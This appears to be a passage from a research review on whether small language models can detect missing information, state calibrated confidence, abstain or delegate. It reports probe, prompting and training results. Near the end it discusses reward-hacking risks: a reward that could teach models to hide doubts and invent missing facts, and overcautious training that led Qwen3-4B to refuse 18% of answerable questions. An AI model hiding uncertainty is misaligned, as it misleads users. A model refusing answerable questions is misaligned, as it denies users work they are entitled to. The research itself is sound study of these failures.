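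The probes may also have used cues that have little to do with sufficiency, such as the amount of text read so far. That cue alone can't explain the results, because the best rule based on it would score about 78. But it could account for part of the score, and the rest could come from detecting that a passage on the right subject has appeared. The long texts are several documents joined together, so the relevant one may be easy to detect from names it shares with the question.

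Kamiński and colleagues ran into this problem with a similar test. They built 423 conversations in which a user reveals one fact per turn, and labelled each turn by whether the model had enough facts. Probes trained on these conversations reached an AUROC of about 0.93. When the team compared only conversations at the same turn, so that the number of turns no longer helped, the AUROC fell to between 0.76 and 0.86. A classifier that used only the words in the user's messages matched the probes overall. Xie and colleagues don't report either check.

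If simple cues are enough for a probe, its flat scores are unsurprising. A 1-billion-parameter model probably encodes whether a passage matches a question, and a probe can learn to use that match to predict sufficiency, even if the model never computed whether the passage contains the answer.

### Probes on harder tests

Matched texts rule out many of these shortcuts. Kamiński and colleagues used questions from MuSiQue that need facts from several paragraphs. To make each question unanswerable, they replaced one needed paragraph with the most similar one that didn't contain the missing fact. Word counts performed at about chance on these pairs, with an AUROC of 0.48, but probes trained on another set of passages, SQuAD 2.0, scored 0.84 to 0.90.

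The smallest model in that comparison had 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show what a 1-billion-parameter model encodes. Within the range tested, size made no consistent difference. AUROC, averaged over all transfers between the four main datasets, rose from 0.73 in Qwen3.5-9B to 0.83 in Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.81 in Gemma 4 12B to 0.76 in Gemma 4 31B.

Probes often fail when the kind of task changes. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on single questions and tested them on the conversations. In three of four models, the probes did no better than chance at the layers where they normally work best. In some layers, they ranked the turns largely in reverse order. Models may have no single signal for "I have enough information" that they could read out in every situation.

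Ordinary trained classifiers also tend to learn features specific to one dataset. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, compared them with a simpler method in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. This method subtracts the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones and uses the difference as a direction. It classifies a new question as unanswerable if the question's activations lie far enough along that direction.

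On questions from the same dataset, the trained classifier found slightly more of the unanswerable ones than the simple direction did. On new datasets, its recall dropped by an average of 30%, compared with 7% for the simple direction. Xie and colleagues' probes are more like the trained classifier, and the team trained and tested them on questions from the same datasets.

The direction still separated the two kinds of question on new datasets, but the best cut-off differed between them. A model that applied one fixed cut-off to such a signal would seem too cautious on some texts and too willing to answer on others.

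### Whether the model uses the signal

To test whether a model's replies depend on the information a probe can detect in its activations, researchers have to change those activations and see whether the replies change.

In an early study, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three instruction-tuned models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on questions about a passage. Probes on the last layer identified unanswerable questions with F1 scores of 76 to 90, even when the models then invented answers. Probes on the first layer, which represents words without their context, scored below 50.

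The team then edited the activations of the 20-billion-parameter model, Flan-UL2, so that no linear probe could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The model's F1 at recognising unanswerable questions fell from 50 to 31, so it had been using at least some of that information. Exact answers to answerable questions also fell, from 87% to 82%, so the edit did other damage too.

Lavi and colleagues also made the models abstain in 96% of cases by adding their direction to the activations strongly enough. Removing it pushed the models to answer even when the passage was insufficient. The effect of adding the direction was partly to be expected, because the team had chosen it from many candidates for increasing the probability of the word "unanswerable" the most. The prompt had also told the models to use that word when they couldn't answer, so the direction may represent the upcoming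 reply as much as a judgement about the passage. The removal test is stronger evidence because the team hadn't selected the direction for that effect.

These experiments show that models with 8 to 20 billion parameters can use a signal about missing information but don't do so reliably. The probe scores of Xie and colleagues don't show whether a model with 1 billion parameters uses such a signal at all.

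The result also depends on when the measurement is taken. Liu and colleagues trained probes on reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters as the models worked on maths problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% by the end. Reasoning may therefore help to create the signal as well as express it. However, some of the rise has simpler explanations. The team averaged the probe's output over all the text so far, which reduces noise as the text gets longer, and by the end a model may already have written that a value is missing.

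### Telling the model that it may decline

If a model can detect that a question is unanswerable but answers anyway because the prompt doesn't say it may decline, adding a sentence that says so should help. Slobodkin and colleagues tested models with an ordinary prompt and with one that included what to reply if the passage didn't contain the answer. The table gives F1 for recognising unanswerable questions. Any attempt to answer counts as judging the question answerable.

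| Model | SQuAD: ordinary | SQuAD: with hint | Natural Questions: ordinary | Natural Questions: with hint | MuSiQue: ordinary | MuSiQue: with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11B | 37.3 | 91.5 | 5.7 | 85.6 | 8.2 | 74.7 |
| Flan-UL2, 20B | 46.3 | 92.3 | 13.8 | 83.9 | 6.8 | 67.3 |
| OPT-IML, 30B | 43.9 | 85.4 | 21.8 | 85.3 | 17.1 | 54.1 |

With the ordinary prompt, the two larger models generally did better. With the hint, the 11-billion-parameter model scored best on two of the three sets and was less than a point behind on the third. The hint raised scores by as much as 80 points but barely changed the probe results, apart from one model on MuSiQue, so it mostly affected how the models used information they already had. It also reduced exact answers on answerable questions by about 7% on average.

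Models also sometimes rank "unanswerable" just below the reply they give. Slobodkin and colleagues had Flan-UL2 keep three candidate replies to each SQuAD question, and counted a question as recognised if any of the three was "unanswerable". This raised F1 from 50 to 65, as one would expect if the model leans towards answering.

Solved examples can bias a model toward answering. Adding two answerable examples to the ordinary prompt lowered OPT-IML's F1 on SQuAD from 44 to 10, apparently because the model learned from them to answer every question. The other two models improved with the same kind of examples, so size alone doesn't explain this sensitivity.

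This is the most direct evidence on how wording interacts with size, but the models are old, come from different developers and are all much larger than 1 billion parameters. Later results suggest that weaker models depend more on the prompt. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a hint that information was missing made a difference for Qwen3-4B but not for GPT-5-mini. On the logic problems of Li and colleagues, solved examples brought Gemma 2 2B almost level with the 27B version.

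But changing the prompt doesn't always help the smaller model. Adding solved examples made the 2B model worse on maths word problems. An instruction also helps only if the model can make the judgement required. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, Kamiński and colleagues found that a one-line instruction to abstain worked better on single questions than a system that used a probe to decide when to withhold the answer. For models of that size, it makes sense to try the instruction before building a probe.

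### Why the same question is harder for a small model

Psychologists face a similar problem with young children, who may fail a reasoning test because the instructions are hard to follow or because they have to keep too much in mind. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) call these difficulties task demands and ask whether they hurt weaker language models more than stronger ones.

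They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, measuring each ability in two ways. To test grammar, for example, they measured a model's preference directly by comparing the probabilities it gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also showed the model both sentences and asked it to reply with 1 or 2 to say which was more grammatical, which requires it to understand the question and connect each number with a sentence.

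The team asked the second version twice, with the sentences in opposite orders. A model that always picks "1" is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores exactly 50%. Without the swap, this habit could look like knowledge or ignorance, depending on where the correct sentences were.

The easier method generally gave better results, and its advantage shrank as models grew. If small models simply lacked the ability, they would have done badly with both methods. Other tests showed the same pattern of results, including word prediction and number puzzles, where the easier method was to choose from a list instead of writing the answer. The advantage also shrank during the training of OLMo 7B, one of the models. A demanding test can therefore make an ability seem to appear at a larger size or later in training than it really does.

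One exception was trick problems, where the effect of size was not statistically clear. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, but larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer of $3. Another exception was the Pythia models, which were trained on far less text than the others and showed little change with size in most tests. On the prompted grammar test, neither the Pythia nor the OLMo models did much better than chance at any size.

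Xie and colleagues found the same pattern, with a gap between probes and replies of 36 points at 1 billion parameters and 8 points at 70 billion. But success at predicting words, which is what base models learn to do, can be measured directly. There is no such measure for judging sufficiency, so researchers have to train a probe, and the probe may contribute some of the ability itself. Hu and Frank also tested only base models, and instruction tuning should make it easier for a model to answer a question about a text. Their work makes it likely that Llama 1B's replies understate its ability, but not that its ability equals the 70B model's.

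### When the format is right and the confidence is still empty

Shen measured format problems separately from the quality of stated confidence. The prompt asked for a letter, a comma and a whole number, such as "B, 85". Llama 3.2 1B followed this format exactly in 27.7% of its replies. A program that also accepted other layouts, if the meaning was clear, recovered a usable confidence from 71.6% of replies. The other ten models each followed the format exactly at least 96% of the time.

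A strict program would therefore have discarded well over half of Llama 1B's readable confidence ratings. But the recovered ratings were little or no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 on the science questions and 0.50 on TruthfulQA. If format had been the only problem, they should have done better.

Llama 1B's low AUROC may be due to guessing rather than poor self-assessment. The model answered about a quarter of the questions correctly, roughly what guessing would give. If a model guesses every time, its right answers differ from its wrong ones only by luck, so no measure of confidence could separate them, and its AUROC would be low even if it assessed its own knowledge accurately.

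Two slightly larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, followed the format and had the knowledge to answer many of the science questions, yet their stated confidence did little or nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. Neither a failure to follow the format nor guessing on every question explains this. The models might still represent internally which answers are right, without that affecting the number they write.

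### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for such a sense in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. They asked each question 50 times to estimate how often a model got it right, then trained a probe to predict that rate from the activations. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating.

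Both probes worked. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. But the two probes read nearly unrelated directions. The cosine of the angle between them, which would be 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that these models contain good information about their accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence.

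The low cosine is weaker evidence than it seems. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and probes that use different combinations of them can have weights at right angles even if their predictions agree. Kamiński and colleagues found that questions nobody can answer seemed to have a separate direction in all six of their models, but the separation disappeared when they adjusted for correlations between dimensions. Miao and Ungar also got a cosine of 0.26 in one layer when they calculated the directions from averages instead of probe weights.

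The direction for stated confidence does affect what the model writes. Adding more or less of it moved the base Qwen model's average stated confidence on maths problems from 29% to 93%. A model's stated confidence can therefore change greatly without any new information about whether its answer is right.

How the question is asked also matters. When the base Qwen model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the directions for confidence and accuracy became opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar suggest that solving the problem interferes with the rating, and they ask for the two separately in their method. Many tests of stated confidence, including Shen's, combine the two. All three models in the study have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the interference is worse in smaller models.

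### Reading a yes before the model writes it

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they could answer a question accurately, then measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" before the model wrote anything. This method needs no trained probe, and it avoids format failures because the model doesn't have to write a reply. Scoring the probabilities by AUROC also removes the effect of a constant bias towards "Yes".

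The team also calculated the same probability at every layer and each word of the prompt, then averaged the results, giving the most weight to the last layer and last word. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the model would answer correctly, averaged over two sets of factual questions and one set of school maths questions.

| Model | Probability at the end of the prompt | Weighted average over layers and words |
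|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The probability at the end of the prompt was only modestly better than chance in all three models, which suggests that format and lean were not the main problems. Averaging helped the two larger models but not the smallest, so the larger ones may hold more information that doesn't reach the reply. We would expect the opposite if small models simply reported badly.

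Three models from three developers can't establish that as a trend. The labels also differed, because each model's came from its own successes, and Phi-3 got two solved examples in its prompt while the others got none. On three harder sets of questions, the 3.8B and 8B models both averaged 0.61. The results do suggest that models hold less information about whether they can answer a question than probes detect about whether a passage contains the answer. Models may fail at the two tasks for different reasons, and a better prompt is more likely to help them judge the passage.

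When Chen and colleagues varied the number of example pairs in the prompt from one to five, results for the 8B and 14B models stayed fairly stable, while results for Phi-3 moved up and down, most of all on trivia. Results from a single prompt are therefore less reliable evidence about a small model than about a large one.

### What instruction tuning adds

More instruction tuning can distort small models' confidence, which is a drawback of using it to help them follow requests. In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Confidence here means the probability a model gives to its answer letter, not a number it writes. The tuned models also used the chat format, which marks who wrote each message.

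| Model | Base: accuracy (%) | Base: ECE | Tuned, in chat format: accuracy (%) | Tuned, in chat format: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 0.07 | 69.1 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 0.06 | 79.3 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 0.04 | 73.0 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 0.04 | 83.2 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 0.06 | 58.1 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 0.10 | 74.5 | 0.25 |

Accuracy and calibration error both rose in every model. Tuning added an average of 0.13 to the expected calibration error, and the chat format added a further 0.03.

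The rise was at least about twice as large in the smaller model of each pair. This may be because smaller models make more errors, rather than because tuning harms their judgement more. A model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. The tuned Gemma 4B has an ECE of 0.42 and an error rate of 42%, and the tuned Gemma 27B has an ECE of 0.25 and an error rate of 26%. Tuning seems to have made both models nearly certain of every answer, and the larger one was right more often. Among the base models, calibration was already good at 4 billion parameters and no better at 27 or 30 billion.

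Tuning also made models more likely to endorse whatever answer they saw. In another test, Sanz-Guerrero put each of the four options in the model's own message and asked for its confidence in that option as a percentage. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that always answered 100% would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.75. Four of the six tuned models came close, with ECEs of 0.65 to 0.71, and all six had higher ECEs than their base versions.

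The models were more confident in an answer placed in their own message than in the same answer placed in the user's. On average, the difference was 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". For percentages, the difference was smaller in the larger Llama than in the smaller one (2 points against 8), but greater in the larger Qwen3 (35 against 20) and the larger Gemma (32 against 12). Larger models can therefore also lean towards high confidence. Developers can reduce this without training by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is.

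### A test that would separate the causes

Most of these studies change one thing at a time, and few use models as small as 1 billion parameters. A better test would compare several sizes from one family, in base and tuned versions, on pairs of texts of equal length. Both texts in a pair would come with the same question, but one would contain a fact needed to answer it and the other would have a similar but useless fact in its place. A model then couldn't tell which text was sufficient from its length or subject.

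The test would start with a control question in the same format, such as whether a certain name appears in the text, with "yes" correct half the time. A model that fails the control has trouble with the format or with questions about a text in general, so we can learn little from its answers about sufficiency. If it passes the control but fails on sufficiency, its problem is more specific to judging sufficiency.

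Next, the researchers would read the probabilities of the two possible replies instead of waiting for text. They would also ask each question twice with swapped labels, so that A means "enough" in one version and "not enough" in the other. Let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be the log-odds of A over B in the two versions, *j* the model's judgement that the text is sufficient, and *b* its lean towards the letter A. If the lean is the same both times, then *L*₁ = *b* + *j* and *L*₂ = *b* − *j*, which gives

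*j* = (*L*₁ − *L*₂)/2 and *b* = (*L*₁ + *L*₂)/2

Suppose *L*₁ is 3 and *L*₂ is 1. The model writes A both times and so contradicts itself, but its lean towards A is 2 and its judgement in favour of "enough" is 1. If *j* separates sufficient texts from insufficient ones with a high AUROC, the model has the information, but its lean keeps that information from showing in its written answers. The swap removes a preference for a letter but not a preference for the verdict "enough". A preference for the verdict would add the same amount to *j* for every text, so it would change the best cut-off but not the AUROC.

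If *j* doesn't separate the texts, the researchers would try other wordings and add solved examples, since the model may have misinterpreted the request. If those fail too, they would train a linear probe on one dataset and test it on another, alongside a classifier given only word counts. If the probe succeeds and the word-count classifier fails, that would show that the model contains the information but doesn't use it in its reply. If the probe fails on the 1-billion-parameter model but works on larger ones from the same family, the small model probably lacks the information, although a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

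## Can small models be trained to report their limits?

Training can also help show what holds small models back. If a model with under 2 billion parameters learns to judge its limits from a few thousand examples, it was already large enough. If it still fails after training, size is a more likely cause, though a better training method might succeed.

The results so far mostly suggest that small size doesn't prevent a model from learning to report its limits. After the same training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model decided which maths problems to hand over at least as well as a 14-billion-parameter one. But much of what it learned was how to recognise hard kinds of problem. None of the experiments trained a model as small as Llama 1B to assess itself.

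### Learning to solve or delegate

Before training, the Qwen3 models that Yang and colleagues tested tried to solve almost everything. The team used the five-attempt rule described earlier to label 2,260 maths problems and 3,266 science questions "solve" or "delegate" for each model, then trained that model to predict the label before trying to answer.

In the simplest supervised version, the model sees a problem and learns to produce only the label. In two other versions, it learns to write a reason before the label. Either the model itself or a much larger Qwen3 model writes these reasons to fit the labels.

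Reinforcement learning gives the model no text to copy. For each problem, the model writes 16 replies, each with a short analysis and a verdict. A verdict that matches the label earns +1 and any other earns −1. Training then makes a reply more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose the label is "delegate" and 4 of the 16 replies match it. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each "delegate" reply has an advantage of 1.73 and each "solve" reply has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 replies are "solve", every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

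That was a serious obstacle for models that nearly always chose "solve", so the team trained the Qwen3 models first on problems where their 16 replies disagreed, then on the full set. Without this warm-up, Qwen3-8B still chose to solve 484 of the 490 test problems, and its macro F1 was 0.49, compared with 0.77 with the warm-up.

The table shows macro F1 after training. "Ability kept" is the model's accuracy on maths problems after training, as a percentage of its accuracy before.

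| Model | Maths, bare labels: F1 | Maths, bare labels: ability kept | Maths, reinforcement learning: F1 | Maths, reinforcement learning: ability kept | Science, reinforcement learning: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.40 | 10.5 | 0.80 | 98.8 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.41 | 13.3 | 0.80 | 100.7 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 89.2 | 0.77 | 101.4 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.73 | 84.3 | 0.75 | 100.9 | 0.57 |
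| OLMo2-7B | 0.30 | 2.1 | 0.89 | 101.9 | 0.69 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.28 | 3.0 | 0.89 | 100.8 | 0.66 |

With reinforcement learning, every model kept nearly all its maths ability, and the smaller Qwen3 models scored slightly higher than the larger ones at assessing themselves. This doesn't show that small models are better judges. Problems are labelled solvable or unsolvable from each model's own attempts, so the share of each label differs between models, and macro F1 tends to fall when one label is rare. For example, a judge that recognises 90% of solvable problems and 70% of unsolvable ones scores 0.81 if 34% are unsolvable, but 0.79 if 20% are. Those are the highest and lowest unsolvable shares for any Qwen3 model on the maths training problems.

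The larger models also had less to learn from in the warm-up, because they gave conflicting verdicts on far fewer problems. Still, the table shows that a model doesn't need many billions of parameters to learn this task.

### Why the labels go out of date

Training on bare labels left Qwen3-1.7B with about a tenth of its ability to solve maths problems. The model may have learned to answer any maths problem with one word, though Yang and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The damage also made labels wrong, because problems that the original model could solve were still labelled "solve" after the model could no longer solve them.

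The team tracked this process in Qwen3-4B over three passes through the science questions. The model's verdicts matched the original labels more and more closely. But when the team retested the model and made new labels, the verdicts matched those less and less, because the model was learning from labels that described an earlier version of it.

All the scores in the table use new labels made after training. Reinforcement learning used the same fixed labels as supervised training, but those labels stayed accurate because the models' abilities barely changed. In a check on maths and coding, 4.5% of labels changed after training. If an unchanged model were labelled twice, with five attempts each time, about 5.4% of its labels would differ by chance.

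The main comparison was somewhat unfair to supervised training, which used a learning rate ten times higher and so changed the models faster. Yang and colleagues therefore tried gentler versions of supervised training on the two smallest models. One of these, LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. It preserved 99% of Qwen3-1.7B's maths ability but reached an F1 of only 0.73, compared with 0.84 for reinforcement learning in the same runs. Loss of ability therefore explains only part of the difference between the methods.

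The team also trained a separate classifier on the untrained models' activations. On maths it scored 0.70 for the 1.7B model and 0.71 for the 4B, so both models already held useful information about which problems they could solve. On science it scored only 0.55 and 0.56, while the models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.66 and 0.67. Training on science therefore seems to have done more than teach the models to report information that a simple classifier could already find in their activations.

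### What the trained models learned

The maths test mixes 300 school exercises, 100 competition-style problems and 90 problems from a hard American competition. A model could score well by delegating most problems that look like those from the hard competition. To measure this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's verdicts among problems from the same source. This kept the number of delegated problems from each source the same but made the choice of which ones to delegate random.

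Shuffling lowered the scores by only 3 to 10 points, so Qwen3-1.7B would still have scored about 0.70 or more if its choices inside each group had been random. Most of its improvement from 0.53 to 0.80 could have come from recognising the kind of problem, and less from telling individual problems apart. The lower science scores fit this explanation, since the science questions all come from one benchmark.

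Recognising hard problems is still useful, and the skill carried over to new material. On Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems the models hadn't trained on, the 4B model chose to solve 91% of the easiest problems and 6% of the hardest, with an F1 of 0.67. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.79 on maths after training only on science, almost as high as after training on maths. Transfer from maths to science was weaker, with scores of 0.63 for the 1.7B model and 0.51 for the 4B.

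Training on maths or science raised both models' scores on 722 Python problems, although neither model had trained on programming verdicts. The better of the two training sets raised the 1.7B model's score from 0.36 to 0.64 and the 4B model's from 0.41 to 0.63, so the smaller model again benefited at least as much.

Yang and colleagues used the Python problems to test whether the models judged their own ability or only general difficulty. They had each Qwen model and a model from another developer, OLMoE-1B-7B, attempt every problem 32 times. When they adjusted for OLMoE's success rate, a Qwen model's verdicts still correlated with its own success at 0.22 to 0.32. The correlation with OLMoE's success was only 0.04 to 0.09 after they adjusted for the Qwen model's own. The verdicts also scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher than a rule that delegated the same number of problems, choosing those OLMoE failed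 most often.

This is good evidence that the verdicts reflect more than what is hard for OLMoE. But OLMoE is a single model with different training, so a policy that learned what is hard for Qwen models in general could also pass the test.

A second experiment compared Qwen models with each other. When Qwen3-1.7B used its own trained policy, the share of problems it chose to attempt almost equalled the share it could solve. When it used the 8B model's policy, the share it attempted was 11 percentage points too high. This shows that each policy matches its model's overall ability. But a policy could achieve that by changing how often the model attempts problems, without predicting which ones it would fail.

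*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's confidence helped predict which questions it declined to answer. The researchers measured its confidence when it had no option to abstain, then gave it that option. Confidence still helped predict which questions it declined after they adjusted for each question's difficulty and for the confidence threshold in the instructions.

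Training also left some information about the model's ability unused. On science questions, agreement among five answers from Qwen3-4B predicted its ability with an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the trained model. On maths, the trained verdict did slightly better than agreement and took about 150 tokens rather than five full solutions.

That saving can make even an imperfect verdict worthwhile. Qwen3-1.7B alone solved 60% of the maths problems. When it handed 96 problems it had selected to a model with 235 billion parameters, the pair solved 73%. Handing over 96 problems picked at random gave 65%.

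### Rewarding honest confidence

Labels can't go out of date if each reward depends on the answer the model has just given. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer, discuss what might be wrong with it and state its confidence *q*. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The second term is the Brier score. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 100% confidence earns 0.40 on average, while stating 70% earns 0.49. In general, if an answer has probability *p* of being right, stating *p* earns the most, an average of *p*². The average reward is therefore highest when the model chooses the most likely answer and states its probability accurately.

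Both terms are necessary. With only the Brier term, a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

The main training set was a version of HotpotQA in which the team removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so a model had to lower its confidence when information was missing. The table compares this reward with an ordinary one based only on whether the answer is right. "New tasks" are six other datasets, including trivia, maths and science.

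| Model | Reward | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | New tasks: AUROC | New tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| OLMo2-7B | Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| OLMo2-7B | With confidence | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | With confidence | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

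In all three models, accuracy on HotpotQA stayed within one point of what training with the ordinary reward achieved. Confidence scores became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in every case, including on tasks outside the training set. Rescaling the scores could not have produced this improvement. On new tasks, confidence still differed from accuracy by about 20 points on average. The HotpotQA test questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, so these scores don't show how well the models had learned to notice when one was missing.

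Even without the new reward, the probabilities Qwen2.5-7B gave to its answers contained some information about whether they were right. After ordinary training, its stated confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA, but the probability it gave to the words of its answer separated them with an AUROC of 0.72. On the new tasks, that probability had an AUROC of only 0.60, below the 0.68 of the model trained to state its confidence.

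All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these results can't show an effect of size. In a side experiment, Damani and colleagues trained classifiers with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to predict whether a 7B model's answers were right. The two smaller classifiers did better when their input included a discussion of possible errors, while the largest did about as well without it. Small models may therefore benefit more from having possible errors written out.

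### Charging for help

Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, indirectly trained Qwen2.5-3B to abstain. They let the model search for information while answering, rewarded it for right answers and penalized it for searching, so searching was worthwhile only when the model was unlikely to know the answer. They could then treat any request to search as "I don't know".

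This method doesn't need a list of which questions the model can answer. On three sets of factual questions, the model became about as good at telling which ones it could answer as models trained specifically to abstain. On questions that need several facts, it was also 7.6% more accurate than earlier methods for reducing searches. A 3-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to ask for help selectively, but the team tested no other size.

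A flat penalty for searching can also discourage searches that a question needs. *SAAS* (2026) adjusts the penalty to the question. It penalizes every search if the model can answer without searching, but only searches beyond the necessary minimum if the model needs to search. The penalty applies only when the final answer is fully correct.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

Reasoning models have a different problem when a question lacks a fact, because they often mention the gap and then carry on. Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward to discourage this. Suppose the working has *n* sentences and the first mention of missing information is in sentence *k*. With *a* equal to 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, the reward is

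*r* = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*

If a model mentions missing information in the fifth of 20 sentences and eventually abstains, it earns 0.625. If it stops after eight sentences instead of 20, it earns about 0.81. The last term is zero when another language model finds no such mention.

Training with this formula could teach a model to hide its doubts. A model that makes up the missing number and never mentions the gap earns 0.5, while one that mentions the gap in the fifth of 20 sentences and then makes up the number earns 0.125. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that, after training, the first mention stayed in about the same place for the 4-billion-parameter models and moved earlier for the 8-billion-parameter one, so the models don't seem to have learned to delay it.

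The team trained three 4B models and one 8B model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The paper's abstract puts the average improvement in abstention at 14.7%, while its results section reports a rise of 0.175 in recall, or 17.5 percentage points. The models' reasoning became 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

Most of the improvement in abstention probably didn't depend on the penalty for extra working. The team also trained the same models with a plain reward for correct answers and justified abstentions. The table gives percentage results on school maths problems.

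| Model | Abstained when needed: plain reward | Abstained when needed: with penalty | Answered correctly: plain reward | Answered correctly: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69.1 | 79.2 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 4B | 71.8 | 61.1 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8 | 72.6 | 76.8 | 76.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 69.8 | 63.0 | 78.6 | 70.6 |

The penalty clearly helped only Phi-4-mini to abstain. On the AbstentionBench questions, the plain reward also raised abstention more in the 4B models, though it lowered their accuracy on answerable questions. The penalty reliably shortened the working, while the plain reward barely did. The 8B model didn't abstain more than the 4B models under either reward, but one model of that size isn't enough to judge the effect of scale.

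### When asking for help becomes a habit

A model that learns to abstain may do it too often. After training with the penalty, Qwen3-4B abstained on 83% of unanswerable questions in one test, up from 79%, but it also declined to answer 18% of the answerable ones.

The size of the reward for abstaining also determines how cautious a model should be. Damani and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Under this rule a model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, so it learns to recognise that one threshold but isn't trained to tell 60% from 90%. On HotpotQA, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.69 under the reward for honest confidence. They add that a model that learns to decline hard questions may stop attempting them and therefore not get better at them.

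A model that asks for help when it is unsure may not take into account the penalty for asking. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested seven models that could consult an expert on multiple-choice questions. All seven asked more often when they were less confident. But they still asked on 20% to 96% of questions when waiting for the expert carried a 0.8-point penalty, which meant asking was never worthwhile.

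A small cost for requesting help should have discouraged requests, but it raised the request rate by 12 to 14 percentage points in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models were therefore affected too. Mentioning a cost may have suggested that help was worth having. A developer who trains a model to delegate should test it with different costs for help, because a model that chooses well when help is free may not do so when each request takes money or a person's time.
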